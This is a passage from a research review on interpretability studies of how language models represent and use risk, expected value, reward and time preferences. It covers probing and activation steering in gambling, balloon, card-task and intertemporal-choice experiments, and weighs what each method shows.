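But steering along this direction may have been a poor way to change what Gemma treats as settled. When asked to label each situation, Gemma was right only 52% of the time, and steering barely changed its labels. (Some of these prompts accidentally repeated the instructions, which makes this check less reliable.) If steering can't change the labels, its failure to change the bets doesn't show that Gemma ignores whether a loss is settled.

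*Reading Is Not Using* (2026) found the opposite mismatch in documents about financial risk. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At the point where the document stated the risk, features associated with risk were about 60 times as active as in neutral documents when the documents were about 2,000 tokens long, and about 30 times as active when they were much longer. At the point where the model made its decision, the same features didn't distinguish the two kinds of document, even when the decision responded to the risk. The information must have reached the decision in a form that these features didn't capture. So failing to read a quantity at one point doesn't prove that the model isn't using it.

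A probe's result may also reflect only the wording of the prompts. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found that a probe could use a model's activations to distinguish prompts that attach pain to an option from prompts that attach pleasure. The paper treats this only as evidence that the information is accessible, because the probe may be detecting the words for pain and pleasure.

### Steering risk-taking in the balloon and card tasks

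Kocielnik and colleagues carried out the most thorough steering study of risk-taking so far, comparing nine ways of building a steering direction in four small chat models. To measure behaviour, they asked each model how many times it would pump a balloon and how many cards it would turn over in the Columbia Card Task. They also gave each model two questionnaires, one asking how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things and the other measuring the Big Five personality traits without mentioning risk.

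The researchers scored behaviour as the log odds that the model picks more than half of the maximum number of pumps or cards. They steered each model in both directions and measured the difference in this score. They counted an effect only if it went the intended way and was more than 3.5 times the typical spread produced by random directions.

| Source of the direction | Example | Behaviour changed | Self-report changed |
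|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 11 of 16 cases | 24 of 32 cases |
| The model's own choices | Set-ups where it would turn many cards, compared with set-ups where it would turn few | 16 of 16 cases | Weakly and inconsistently |
| Descriptions of risk-takers and of personalities | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0 of 40 cases | 31 of 40 cases |

(Each case is one direction tested in one model, with one task or questionnaire.)

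Directions built from descriptions made the models describe themselves as bolder but didn't make them play more boldly, even at eight times the standard dose. Han and colleagues' personality prompts had a similar effect, so the earlier mismatch between self-reports and behaviour wasn't just a result of prompting. Combining directions can push a model's self-report and behaviour in opposite ways.

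The task instructions seemed to be an exception because they changed both, but "as many cards as possible" refers to quantity as well as risk, so a model could follow it by favouring large numbers. The researchers therefore built 12 directions for quantities, task wording and answer formats, and removed them from the steering directions. The instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, with most of the loss coming from removing the quantity cues, while the directions built from the models' own choices kept 74%.

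This comparison is slightly biased against the instructions. In both tasks, taking more risk means choosing a larger number, so removing "more" from a direction may also remove some of the risk-taking. The researchers acknowledge that quantity cues may be part of the intended behaviour.

### One direction for each task

Steering with a direction built from card choices hardly changed the number of pumps. It should have changed it more if a single internal variable for willingness to take risks controlled both games. The table gives each effect as the odds of picking more than half of the maximum when the researchers steered towards risk, divided by the odds when they steered away from it.

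| How the researchers built the direction | Effect on the same task | Effect on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations, card task | 2.34 times | 1.13 times |
| Average activations, balloon task | 5.10 times | 1.03 times |
| Trained probe, card task | 5.87 times | 1.09 times |
| Trained probe, balloon task | 2.12 times | 1.03 times |

Overall, the directions kept 7% of their effect on the other task, with a 95% interval of 3% to 13%. So these models have internal patterns that strongly affect risky choices, but the patterns are specific to each task, with little sign of one general risk variable. Similarly, people's scores on different risk tasks barely correlate.

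The own-choice directions also may not capture a willingness to take risks. The card set-ups differ in the number of loss cards and in the size of the gains and losses, and a sensible player turns more cards when the odds are better. Steering might therefore make the model represent a dangerous set-up as safe without changing its willingness to take risks. Comparing set-ups with the same odds in which the model chose differently would help to separate these explanations.

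The tasks may also share some processing that the directions don't reveal. The own-choice directions kept only 40% of their effect on behaviour when the researchers deleted the other behaviour-changing directions from the activations at every layer, and not just from the steering direction. Any shared processing could be related to risk, or to something as ordinary as producing a number.

The study covers fairly small models and single decisions. Each model stated its plan in advance, so the results don't show what would make it stop as the balloon grew. The balloon measurements are also weaker than the card measurements, because the models rarely answered the balloon prompt with a bare number. Valid answers received only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% for the card task. The researchers calculated the balloon scores from that 4%, so the scores may not match the number a model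 would give in a full sentence.

This weakness doesn't explain the lack of carry-over from balloons to cards, because the researchers measured it on the card answers. But they built the direction from the balloon answers, so the direction may have been poor to start with.

### Evidence for a broader risk direction

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) found more carry-over in Gemma-2-9B. The model chose repeatedly between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100. After each choice, the researchers kept the chosen gamble and replaced the other with a random one, so gambles the model preferred stayed longer. They used 3,000 choices to estimate how strongly the model preferred every possible combination of odds. They then fitted a regression to predict these estimates from the model's activations, and used its weights as the steering direction.

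Steering this way changed how often Gemma preferred a gamble to a certain payment, how risky it rated 150 real activities, and how it completed sentences about them. A direction built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect on Gemma's choices. This agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that choices are a better source than descriptions.

The effect on the ratings suggests that choosing gambles and judging their risk share something inside the model, but there are other explanations. Almost anyone prefers a higher chance of $100, so the regression may have found how attractive a gamble is rather than how risky it is. The published test prompt lists the risky gamble as option A, and if the researchers never swapped the order, steering that only made the model favour "A" would look like risk-seeking. Steering changed choices most at layer 39, close to the output, where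 a direction can act almost directly on the answer, but it changed ratings most at layer 8. The researchers built a separate direction for each layer, so these two effects come from different directions.

Lee and colleagues used features from layer 22 of the same Gemma model and of Llama 3.1 8B to predict what share of its balance each model would bet, after controlling for the balance and the number of rounds played. On the slot machine, the features explained 17% of the variation in Gemma and 11% in Llama. These are weak predictions, and a formula fitted to one game predicted bets in another game less accurately than guessing the average.

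The researchers then steered with the direction that the formula relied on, which changed the bets no more than random directions did. Steering with a direction built by comparing high-bet and low-bet rounds did change them. Removing this direction also lowered the average bet, by 3.7% of the balance in Gemma and 5.2% in Llama, so the models seem to rely on this information normally. The effect may be overstated, because the researchers picked the six layers where steering worked best after an attempt at layer 22 had failed.

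They also removed a direction that tracked the remaining balance. Gemma then bet more, so information about its balance seems to normally restrain its bets. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model uses an internal representation of a quantity relevant to risk.

In Gemma, directions built in one game often worked in another. Seven of ten combinations moved the bets as predicted, one short of the pass mark that Lee and colleagues had set in advance. All three failures involved a game in which the model already took the risky option in 82% of rounds, leaving little room for an increase. This result isn't directly comparable with the 7% that Kocielnik and colleagues report, because Lee and colleagues counted how often the effect went the right way, and a small effect could pass. The size of the effect is a better guide to how much the games share, and by that measure the evidence still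 favours mostly separate mechanisms.

### Expected value and reward in larger models

A model that learns from past balloons needs to compare the reward it expected with the reward it got. The difference is called the reward prediction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 70B as it learned from rewards in three simple tasks, using only the record in its prompt. Some of the model's internal features closely matched the reward prediction error. When the researchers intervened on these features, the model's internal estimates of each action's value also changed.

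This is strong evidence that a model trained only to predict text can update estimates of value within a prompt. It makes it less plausible that language models in general can't learn from a list of payoffs, though it doesn't show that the older models in the balloon experiment could update their estimates this way.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred and calculated a score for each outcome from the answers. Probes could predict these scores from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models. In more capable models, the score for a lottery was also closer to the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This held even when the prompt didn't state the probabilities. For example, the score for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the scores for individual candidates.

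The probes also predicted a variance for each outcome. This variance describes how uncertain the model's preference is, not how spread out the payoffs are, so it isn't a measure of risk.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of "value neurons" whose activity during ordinary text generation tracks how much reward the model can expect from its current position. The finding concerns the model's own progress, so it doesn't show whether the same neurons respond to the value of a gamble in a prompt.

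The order of these calculations may also affect what a model chooses. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) studied a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. The model represented its uncertainty about the elements and its choice in the early layers, but it represented how useful an element would be for later discoveries only in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that the model may choose before working out this longer-term value. Switching off the neurons most closely related to uncertainty and to longer-term value supported the idea that both play a part in the model's choices.

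A similar delay could affect a model that has to answer the balloon question with a single token, though nobody has tested this. None of these studies of larger models removed a representation of stated odds to see whether the model's gambles stopped following the odds.

### A small model trained only on arithmetic

In an older experiment, reported in *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained Arithmetic-GPT, a model with about 10 million parameters, on one million equations. A typical one was 0.5*100=+50. Others added or subtracted two such products, or multiplied an amount by a discount factor for each period of waiting. These are the calculations needed to find the expected value of a gamble or the present value of a delayed payment. The model never saw ordinary language or human choices during this training.

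The researchers then wrote gambles and delayed rewards as equations and recorded the model's activations. They fitted a regression to predict people's choices from the activations. The table shows how much of the variation in people's choices each method explained, using the larger dataset for each type of choice.

| What the researchers used to predict people's choices | Gambles | Delayed rewards |
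|---|---|---|
| Activations of Arithmetic-GPT | 70.8% | 95.5% |
| The same, after training with the answers removed and the signs scrambled | 61.4% | 80.1% |
| The same, with no training | 21.0% | 21.1% |
| Activations of LLaMA-3-70B | 66.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaMA-3-70B's own choices | 14.2% | 3.0% |
| Standard psychological formula | 51.5% | 36.1% |

The two LLaMA rows clearly show the difference between holding information and using it. A suitable regression on the model's activations predicted people's choices very well, but the model's own choices hardly resembled theirs.

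Arithmetic-GPT's success suggests that some human-like patterns can come from learning to calculate expected values, without training on human opinions or behaviour. When the model was trained on realistic frequencies of probabilities and sums, its internal scale for probabilities was distorted in much the same way as people's judgements are. But realistic frequencies made little difference to the predictions. A version trained on evenly spread numbers explained 69.3% of the variation for gambles and 96.1% for delayed rewards.

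The experiment shows that training on these sums produces useful internal information, but not whether a chat model would use it. Nor does it show that large models calculate expected values when they gamble. Arithmetic-GPT made no choices, and the regression had hundreds of adjustable weights, compared with a handful in the psychological formulas. For delayed rewards, the researchers set how much waiting matters by putting a discount factor of 0.85 per year into the equations.

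### Where a model represents time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chooses between short-term and long-term options. They used probes, activation patching and a faster method that estimates each component's effect mathematically. All three methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the second half of the model.

Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. In patching experiments with 71 pairs of prompts, the attention step of layer 24 and the feed-forward step of layer 35 had the largest effects. Because patching disrupted the model's normal choices, these results are better evidence that the model uses these components than a successful probe would be.

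The activations arranged time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, along a curve. This arrangement changed before the model replied. Activations for prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily at the marker that ends the user's message, but had separated cleanly a few tokens later, just before the reply began. The model seems to turn a detailed representation of time into a choice between two options before it writes its first word.

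The model represented time in an orderly way, but in about half of the deadline test cases it still chose an investment that couldn't pay out in time. The same layers also contained readable information about how reliable a chain of reasoning had been so far, which is unrelated to time. So the fact that information can be read from these layers doesn't show that it has a special role in choices about time.

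A probe read the preference with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but steering worked better a few layers earlier. One plausible reason is that the choice is largely determined by layer 26, so it is easy to read there, but few layers remain in which a change could affect it.

At layer 22, the strongest useful steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. Stronger steering made the text worse, perhaps because it moved the activations in a straight line while the model's representation of time is curved. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the steering evidence as suggestive. The evidence comes from one small model, and the odds of preferring a long-term answer don't translate directly into a discount rate.

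### From long-term plans to money

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026), a later study, connects steering to money more directly and in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Mráz and Shenk built a direction from answers to 400 questions about planning. One pair of answers contrasted what a team could deliver in 30 days with the position it wanted in ten years. The direction correctly classified 96% of new answers of this kind and 77% of answers that implied a time horizon without mentioning time.

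The researchers then asked the model to advise a user who could have one sum now or another later. They varied the delay from one hour to ten years and the later sum up to 100 times the immediate one. They had not used any of these questions to build the direction. The table shows the results of steering at layer 40.

| Steering | Share of answers that chose to wait | Average size of later sum needed, as a multiple of the immediate one |
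|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 36.3% | 8.34 |
| None | 54.7% | 2.67 |
| Towards the long term | 80.4% | 1.12 |

Random directions of the same size had smaller effects that didn't consistently go one way. Most of the change came at long delays, which fits a change in patience better than a general push towards the word "now" or "later". At a ten-year delay, the model always took the immediate sum when steered towards the short term, even when the later sum was 100 times as large. It would wait for less than twice the immediate sum when steered towards the long term, roughly what 6% annual interest would produce.

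So one direction can move a model from extreme impatience to a discount rate similar to bank interest rates. But Mráz and Shenk point out that the long-term answers in their training questions were often more abstract and more concerned with prevention, so the direction may carry those qualities as well as patience. The strongest steering was also a large disturbance, at up to 63% of the usual size of the activations.

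Steering along the direction affected trip planning as well as choices about money. In a trip-planning test, moderate steering towards the long term increased the share of common-sense checks that the model's itineraries passed. Steering towards the short term reduced that share, as did very strong steering towards the long term.

Mráz and Shenk added the direction but did not remove it. Removing it and repeating the money questions could show whether Qwen3-32B normally relies on it to weigh a delay. If it does, the model's choices should then differ less between a one-day wait and a ten-year wait.
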